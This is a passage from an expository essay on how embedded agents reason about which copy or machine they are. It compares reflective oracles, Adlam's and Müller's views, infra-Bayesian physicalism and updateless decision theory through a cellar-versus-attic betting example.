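The agent can represent its location when location affects what it will experience. If a camera will turn on in an hour and show a skylight only in the attic, the probability that the agent will see a skylight equals the probability that it is in the attic. Similarly, if only the attic machine overheats in the Heating Up game, the probability *p* is the agent's forecast that trying for all ten prizes will bring a reward of ten. A machine with the oracle can compute this forecast to any precision, though without evidence about location it still depends only on the prior.

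Some differences never affect the agent's inputs. Suppose the attic machine's heat will injure someone after the program has finished, and neither copy will ever receive information about the injury. A designer may want the program to take this risk into account, but no forecast of the program's own history gives the probability that it is in the attic.

Predicting its own actions does not help the agent here, because both copies have the same probability of taking each action. Wyeth also finds that, with the oracle, a joint model of actions and percepts gives every history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as a pair of separate models for the agent and its environment. He expects learning from one's own actions to matter in games against copies and suggests choosing a "cooperative" oracle for those games, but says he hasn't studied this yet.

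### What the world would have to contain

These agents can be part of their world only if the world contains a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues explicitly assume that the laws of physics run on a machine with access to the same oracle as the agent. If the real world is an ordinary computation, nothing in it can run the agent exactly. The agent could still learn such a world, because the reflective class contains every computable one. But that world could not contain the agent, and this was the original complaint against Solomonoff's predictor.

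Wyeth answers that some problems of embedded agency have little to do with limited computing power. For example, radiation can corrupt a powerful agent's decisions as well as a weak one's, so it makes sense to study that problem without limiting computing power. He acknowledges that this approach risks becoming a "theory of nothing", since every agent in a bounded world is itself bounded. One could imagine giving the agent and its world more and more computing power, but the result might depend on which gained it faster. He also no longer thinks that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how to reason with limited resources.

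Saying that a world has a reflective oracle does not settle which one it has. Suppose two agents each press a red or a blue button and win a prize only if they press the same colour. This game has three Nash equilibria: both press red, both press blue, or each presses either button half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The same two agents, with the same code and evidence, would therefore be certain that both will press red under one oracle and that both will press blue under another. If the first agent used the red oracle and the second used the blue one, each would be certain of a match, but they would press different colours and lose.

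Wyeth and colleagues accept that the assumption that all agents share an oracle is hard to justify. They find it more sensible when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture. It seems natural for two copies of one program to share an oracle, but neither copy learns from this which machine is running it.

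The choice of oracle also affects what the agent can compute. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. Requiring beliefs to be computable with some oracle would therefore exclude nothing. But Leike and colleagues prove that no single program that works with every reflective oracle can decide which programs halt. If a program prints 1 when another program halts and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if it printed 1 whether or not the other program halts. So when machine *i* starts the agent only if program *i* halts, no single method that works with every reflective oracle can compute the agent's posterior over the machines.

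If the oracle is limit computable, the reflective agents' optimal policies are too, which brings the theory closer to real computers than AIXI, whose exact choices are not limit computable. Their forecasts are no improvement in this respect, because Solomonoff's were already limit computable. An ordinary computer could search for the oracle and estimate *p* from its current guesses, but the search might later find that those guesses have no consistent continuation and backtrack. An agent with the oracle itself could compute *p* to any precision from the start.

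## The case against one probability distribution over locations

An agent with a computable prior, a universal prior or a reflective oracle assigns a probability to being in the cellar. Some philosophers and mathematicians doubt that it needs this probability to decide what to do, for example when it is offered a bet. Suppose the same program runs in the cellar and the attic with the same inputs, and a bookmaker offers each copy a bet that wins £3 if its machine is in the cellar and loses £2 if it is in the attic. A program that gives the cellar probability *p* has an expected gain, in pounds, of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2, so it should accept if *p* exceeds 0.4.

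### Probabilities that express goals

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that rationality does not require any particular value of *p*. Her argument covers only pure self-locating uncertainty, in which all the candidate locations belong to one possible world. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only "superficial" self-locating uncertainty. That person slept for six hours in one possible world and seven in another, and a biological process determined which happened. The program's uncertainty is pure, because the engineer installed it on both machines and no such process put it on one rather than the other. A description of the world that mentions both installations leaves nothing out.

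Some of the earlier mathematics still holds under this distinction. If the engineer picks a single machine at random and installs the agent only there, the candidate locations belong to different worlds. The agent's probabilities should then follow the engineer's method of choosing, and they may be as hard to compute as before. Adlam's objection applies when the engineer installs the agent on every machine.

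With an ordinary bet, experience can show which probabilities serve a given goal. A gambler who wants the greatest total winnings over a thousand throws of a die still has to find out how often it lands on six. A pure case leaves nothing of this kind to find out. The copies are in the same state, so they all follow the same strategy, and the goal they pursue by it has the form

G = Σ *c*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ, summed over the machines *i*,

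where *W*ᵢ is what the copy on machine *i* wins and *c*ᵢ is how much its winnings count. Dividing each *c*ᵢ by the total of all the weights gives numbers that work exactly like probabilities. Whoever chooses the weights has therefore already chosen the probabilities.

If both copies count equally, accepting the bookmaker's bet gives G = 3 − 2 = 1, so the program should accept. If the attic copy counts three times as much, G = 3 − 6 = −3, and the program should decline, as it would if it assigned a probability of 1/4 to being in the cellar.

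Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert to show that equal weights are not the only option. Experimenters replace a sleeping woman with five copies, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year. When the copies wake, each must bet on which number is hers. If the copies are weighted equally, they should bet on 1, because two of the five will win. If the copies are weighted by mass, and their masses end up roughly proportional to their numbers, they should bet on 10, because that copy has about 10/18 of the total mass. Adlam's argument requires only that weighting people by mass, though eccentric, is not irrational.

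Adlam's other example gives a better reason for unequal weights. Some cosmological theories imply that random fluctuations will produce vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which exist for a moment with a full set of false memories. Many of them could have exactly your present experiences. If you bet on whether you are one, you might reasonably ignore their winnings, since they will vanish before they can spend anything. You would then bet as if you were certain not to be a Boltzmann brain. Adlam compares self-locating probabilities to a "caring measure", a term from Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics.

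A selfish copy might object that it wants to win its own bet and doesn't care about G. Adlam answers that this wish can't guide its choice, because no strategy favours it over its twin. Nor can it test a value of *p* by betting repeatedly. To follow the same copy from one round to the next, someone would have to identify it by its history, and then its candidate locations would belong to different worlds. This seems right about betting. But the selfish copy still has a clear aim that no set of weights expresses, and a defender of self-locating probabilities can say that they exist for cases like this, where someone knows what they want but not where they are.

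### The indifference principle

The defender then needs a reason for choosing a value of *p* that does not depend on success at betting. Elga's indifference principle, which Weatherson attacked with his story about Morgan, offers one. It requires equal credence in positions in the same world that nobody could tell apart from the inside. In Elga's example, Dr Evil learns from a reliable message that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him. Under this principle, he should consider himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original. The program in the cellar should likewise set *p* to 1/2, expect to gain 50p, and accept the bet.

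Adlam objects that equal division depends on how one divides up the possibilities, a problem that philosophers call Bertrand's paradox. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor made of boards as wide as the needle is long. How likely is it to land across a crack? If all angles are equally likely, the answer is 2/π, or about 0.64. If instead all values of the needle's extent across the boards are equally likely, from zero up to its full length, the answer is 1/2. (Both calculations assume that the needle's distance from the nearest crack is random.)

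Which of these answers is correct depends on how the person drops the needle. Someone who drops it without looking will probably produce all angles equally often, but someone who aims at the cracks will not. Equal division is therefore a rule of thumb for guessing a process's symmetries, and experiments can correct the guess. No process places the program on one of its two machines, so Adlam sees nothing that could make one division correct. For example, dividing the probability equally between machines gives the cellar 1/2, but dividing it equally among atoms would give more to the thicker machine.

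The philosopher David Builes defends a version of the principle that fixes the division in advance, with one share for each complete centred world. Adlam replies that a "Die Principle" could just as well assign one share to each side of a die, and it would be wrong whenever the die was loaded. Builes also points out that the hypothesis of being at one centre is neither simpler nor more explanatory than that of being at another. Adlam agrees but denies that this supports equal probabilities. She argues that the reasons for and against each face of a fair die happen to balance, whereas in a pure case no reason could favour any location, however one divides them. She concludes that consistency is the only constraint on such probabilities.

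Elga has a further argument, which involves a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. A man named Al and his duplicate go to sleep, someone tosses the coin, and both wake up. One of them then learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that he should give heads a probability of 10 percent. Suppose that before the news he gave probability *a* to being Al, whichever way the coin had landed. If he conditionalizes on the news, his probability for heads is

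0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)),

which equals 0.1 only if *a* is 1/2. If *a* were 0.9, he would end up thinking that heads and tails were equally likely.

The argument also counts against a universal prior. If a reference computer makes the cellar 512 times as probable as the attic, a program that received similar news about its machine would give heads a probability of about 98 percent.

Adlam blocks the argument by denying that the man's probabilities before the news have to match his probabilities after it. Once he hears it, only one location is left in each possible world, so he is uncertain only about the coin, and the way it was tossed determines the probability of each outcome. She thinks that before he hears it, a probability conditional on such news has no clear meaning. This position is consistent, but a program that followed it and expected news of this kind tomorrow could not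 use today's probabilities to plan its response.

Adlam's view also has an odd consequence for large groups of copies. Suppose the engineer runs the program on a thousand machines, all with fans, so the program can be certain that its machine has one. If he removes one fan, it seems the program should still be almost certain, but on her view it may give any probability to being on the machine without a fan. She accepts this abrupt change. The weights the program gives the machines affect its conclusion only when some machines have fans and others don't.

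On Adlam's view, the program must decide whose winnings count before it can answer the bookmaker. Either answer can be rational, as long as no copy has a negative weight. A negative weight could lead the program to accept bets on which every copy loses. The demand for computable beliefs is much easier to meet in pure cases, because a designer who is free to choose any weights can choose computable ones, and there is no incomputable ideal for them to fall short of.

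### States instead of locations

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, agrees that facts about the world do not settle purely self-locating questions, but thinks some of them have answers. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him on a computer. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation, and the doctor laughs because the patient already knows every fact about what will happen. An outside observer could not settle the question by experiment, since the simulated person will remember the hospital either way. Müller wants a theory the patient could use to work out what to expect.

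His theory describes an agent at a given moment by its "self state" instead of its location. A self state is a pattern of data that includes unconscious memories as well as present experience. The pattern is not in any particular place, although many physical things may represent it. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) compares asking which of these things the agent really is to asking whether the number five is the fingers of the left hand or of the right. If the cellar and attic copies are in the same self state *x*, the program is simply *x*.

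In the simplest version of the theory, a self state is a finite string of bits. An agent in state *x* moves next to either *x*0 or *x*1, so it never forgets anything. The chance of moving to *x*0 is

P(0 | *x*) = M(*x*0) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1)),

where M is Solomonoff's prior. This is the normalized form of Solomonoff's predictor, but here P is not the agent's opinion. It is a law of nature that acts directly on self states, including those of things that have no opinions.

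In this theory, the external world emerges from these chances. For any computable world with a rule for tracking one agent through it, there is a probability of at least 2^(−*K*) that the agent's chances converge to the ones it would have as part of that world, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that generates those chances. Simple worlds are therefore more probable. An agent will also usually find that other people see what it expects them to see, if their states contain much more information than the rule that governs them.

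The same formula covers duplicates. Suppose someone copies Alice, shows the two copies different things, copies each of them again, and continues for ten rounds. There are now 1,024 people who remember being Alice. Under the theory they are all equally real, and if Alice began in state *x*, her chance of becoming the one in state *y* was P(*y* | *x*). These chances need not be equal, because P favours futures that are easy to compress. Suppose one copy sees fifty zeros and another sees fifty random bits. If, given *x*, describing the zeros takes 10 bits and describing the random bits takes 50, Alice is about 2^40 times as likely to see the zeros. Both copies will exist, and no outside record could show which future she got.

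The theory gives the same kind of answer about Boltzmann brains. Müller holds that you should never bet on being one, however many there are. A brain formed by chance has surroundings almost unrelated to its contents, so whatever it observes next will look like noise and be very hard to compress. An ordinary future on Earth follows from regularities already in your present state, so it is far more probable.

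To decide on the bet, the program can ask whether its next state will contain the message "won £3" or the message "lost £2", but it cannot ask which machine is running it. If both messages are about equally easy to compress given *x*, the chances are roughly even and the program should accept. However, the theory predicts only what holds for every universal computer, and the choice of computer can determine whether the chance of a single message is above or below 0.4. McQueen and Müller admit that the theory does not quite supply numbers, and they suggest that an agent choose one version of P long before any duplication and keep to it. If no message ever arrives, the program has no outcome to bet on under this theory.

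P is limit computable but not computable. This is no objection to P as a law of nature, since a law can hold without the chances being calculated in advance. But a program that bets according to P can only estimate it, without an error bound.

### What are the chances chances of?

The paper by McQueen and Müller is an "adversarial collaboration", in which two people who disagree write together to find exactly where their views differ. McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, asks what moves from one self state to the next. One answer is a self that exists in addition to the states and jumps between them. Suppose a surgeon divides a patient's brain and puts the halves in two bodies. The patient has a chance of about 0.5 of becoming each of the resulting people, so the self jumps into one of them and the other apparently has no self. Similarly, if a family member's self jumped into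 the state of a Boltzmann brain, the person you went on talking to would have no self.

The alternative is that a self is only a series of suitably connected states, a view McQueen takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit could connect these states by their continuity in space and time, but bit strings have no location. Psychological continuity does not pick out a single successor either, because there are states in which you read the next sentence, reread this one, or stop reading. Connecting each state to its most probable successor would mean that nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

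Müller replies that the theory needs self states but no selves. All of Alice's successors are conscious, and she can use P to work out what to expect without a further fact about which of them she becomes. He compares this to quantum mechanics, where physicists use probabilities successfully but disagree about what they mean. Some of Alice's successors will have seen very improbable things and will reject the theory, but he says she is very unlikely to end up as one of them. McQueen could fairly answer that "she" and "end up as" are the notions he asked about. The comparison with quantum mechanics is also weaker than it looks, because physicists can repeat an experiment and count the outcomes. McQueen and Müller agree that this doesn't generally work for the chances in Müller's theory, and that the meaning of those chances needs further work.

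McQueen's other objection concerns Boltzmann brains. A self state includes more than the agent is aware of. Müller had given the example of an insect about to crawl off a table, whose nervous system may register the edge although the insect does not notice it. McQueen suggests that the unconscious part of a Boltzmann brain's state might likewise register the chaos around it, which would make the brain's disintegration the predictable next step. Müller answers that nearly all such brains, because they form by random fluctuation, have no significant information about their surroundings, conscious or unconscious. This is a good reply for the typical brain, and it does not depend on how many there are.

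McQueen and Müller agree, however, that an agent usually has access to only part of its self state, and that the theory does not yet explain how it should predict from that part. Such an agent has to divide its confidence among the complete states it might be in, which is much like dividing it among machines. A program that can read all of its own memory may have less of this uncertainty than a person.

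### Which computations the world runs

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, the agent still reasons about a physical world. But it tries to work out which computations that world runs, and whether its own code is among them, rather than where in the world it is. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the underlying philosophy as the view that something exists if the universe carries out a particular computation, anywhere and in any way.

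An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and an agent that uses it plans for the worst distribution in the set. This suits an embedded agent because the agent can assert the part of a hypothesis it understands without assigning probabilities to the rest.

The theory starts with a finite list of programs, which includes the agent's own code applied to every history of actions and observations it might have. A table gives one possible output for each program. The agent does not know which table is correct or what state the physical world is in, so each of its hypotheses is a set of joint distributions over tables and physical states. The description of the physical states can use whatever terms suit the physics and does not have to identify the agent.

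A procedure called the bridge transform then works out which programs the world runs. It relies on the idea that if a world runs a program, something in that world depends on the program's output. Suppose a program prints 0 or 1 and, under some hypothesis, a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The other 0.3 is the part of the lamp's behaviour that would be the same whatever the program printed.

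This test fails if the agent's hypotheses are single distributions. Nearly every program then counts as running, just as one might say the universe is always running "2 + 2". To learn whether the world depends on an output, the agent has to consider different outputs without first fixing their probabilities.

The agent can apply the test to itself. A history counts as real if the world runs the agent's code on every earlier stage of that history. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its code follows the policy in every real history, then calculates the worst expected loss that its hypotheses allow. The loss depends on which computations the world runs and what they output. The agent doesn't have to specify a machine, because any machine that runs its code counts. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one, or many. A bridge hypothesis, by contrast, needs bits to specify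 which object in the world is the agent. Kosoy and Appel complain that an agent with such hypotheses starts out thinking it is about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot.

The cellar and the attic run the agent's code on the same history, and the theory counts this as one fact about computation. The agent therefore has no probability for being in the cellar. The bet still matters, because once the copies learn their results, the world runs the code on two histories, one with a win and one with a loss. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for a selfish agent depends only on its best-off copy. Accepting the bet gives that copy £3 and declining gives it nothing, so the agent should accept. It should accept even if the attic copy would lose £1,000.

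### More computations are never worse

Judging by the best-off copy is one way to satisfy the monotonicity principle, which requires that the agent's loss never increase when the world runs more computations. The principle follows from a limitation of the bridge transform, which can show that a world runs a program but never that it doesn't. This is because a more detailed description of the lamp might always reveal a dependence that a rougher one missed. An agent that plans for the worst therefore treats any harmful computation that might be running as though it were, so it can never count a world as better for running fewer computations.

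Suppose a selfish agent cares only about two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be its worst outcome and having both must be its best, even if it hates green rooms. Death is therefore the worst thing that can happen to such an agent, and an extra copy of it can never make things worse. For an agent with wider concerns, nothing could be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about.

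Most people can imagine lives that are worse than no life at all, and Kosoy considers this conflict with the principle the strongest objection to the original theory. She and Appel suggest that human beings may not think as consistent physicalists, that people who seem to prefer death to suffering may give some probability to an afterlife, or that perhaps we should accept the principle, odd as it is. A simple repair would be to assume that the world runs only the programs the hypothesis requires. But then a more detailed description of the world could contradict the agent's earlier conclusions, when it should only make them more precise.

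*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier formulation and presents new definitions that remove it. A designer can then give an agent preferences under which some computations are worse than nothing, and no longer has monotonicity as a reason to judge a group of copies by the luckiest one. Someone writing a program for the bookmaker's bet must then decide how to weigh a £3 win on one machine against a £2 loss on the other, which is the choice of weights that Adlam described.

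The original theory uses finite lists of programs and physical states and a fixed time limit, so a program could in principle evaluate every policy. Computability becomes a problem again when the lists are infinite. The agent needs a prior over its hypotheses, and the obvious candidate would weight them by simplicity, as Solomonoff did. Kosoy and Appel left finding a natural prior of this kind as an open problem. They also found no obvious physicalist counterpart to AIXI, because the theory identifies an agent by its source code and AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no source code.

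### One policy for every copy

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDASSA, later moved to updateless decision theory, which makes the choice of weights explicit. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible input, by evaluating how well things would go if every copy of the agent followed it. The agent does not first use its inputs to work out where it is.

The agent compares two policies for the bookmaker's bet. If every copy accepts, the cellar copy gains £3 and the attic copy loses £2. If every copy declines, neither gains or loses anything. An agent that cares equally about both copies should accept, and one that cares three times as much about the attic copy should decline. Neither agent needs to assign a probability to being in the cellar. The dispute over Sleeping Beauty also matters much less, because an agent that adds up the winnings of all its copies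 bets as if it accepted 1/3, while one that averages them within each world bets as if it accepted 1/2. Adlam cites Stuart Armstrong's "anthropic decision theory", which likewise determines how an agent should act once it has specified how much it cares about each copy.

Dai pointed out two difficulties with UDASSA that help explain the move. One is that people want to know what will happen to them next, and they can't work that out from UDASSA. Suppose someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow, making three of you. Should you expect to be the original with probability 1/2, because you had an even chance at the first copying and nobody copied the original again, or with probability 1/3? UDASSA assigns a weight to each momentary experience but has no rule for linking experiences into one person's life. Dai thought that a strict follower of UDASSA would have to stop asking what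 "I" will become and use the weights only to make choices.

If the weights serve only to make choices, it is less clear that they measure anything outside the agent. Dai also found it counterintuitive to let choices depend on the extra weight that UDASSA may give to thicker computers. If the weights express how much an agent cares about each copy, program length can be one factor among several in setting them. Human values are complicated, so Dai saw no reason why the right weights should be as simple as possible. He said he was still undecided between this reading and one in which the weights measure how much each experience exists.

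Updateless choice also has problems. Suppose a camera shows one copy that it is in the attic, and the engineer offers it a deal in which it pays £2 and the copy in the cellar receives £3. An updateless agent that cares equally about both copies will pay, although the copy that pays knows it will get nothing back. If this agent is selfish in the ordinary sense, that looks like a mistake. Using weights of care in place of beliefs is also risky. An agent that would find it unpleasant to be in the attic could stop caring about the attic copy and then bet as if it were certain to be in the cellar, and this would not be an error under the theory.

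If the weights measure how much an agent cares about each copy, the main argument for a universal prior over copies also fails. That argument is that dominance protects the agent from large losses when the engineer chooses a machine by a method the agent did not foresee. But when the engineer installs the program on every machine, there is no choice to predict. The agent can then use computable weights, such as 2^(−*i*) for the copy on machine *i*, and they cannot be factually wrong because they express only how much it cares.

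An agent that doesn't ask which machine it is on can still be wrong about which machines run it. Suppose the engineer installs the agent on every machine, but machine *i* starts it only if program *i* halts. The agent knows that program 1 halts, and is offered a bet that wins £6 on machine 3, loses £1 on machine 1, and has no effect anywhere else. With weights of 2^(−*i*), accepting is worth 6/8 − 1/2 = 0.25 if program 3 halts and −0.5 if it doesn't. If the agent gives probability *q* to program 3 halting, it should accept when *q* exceeds 2/3. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so the agent needs probabilities for computations that it has not finished, which logical induction could supply.
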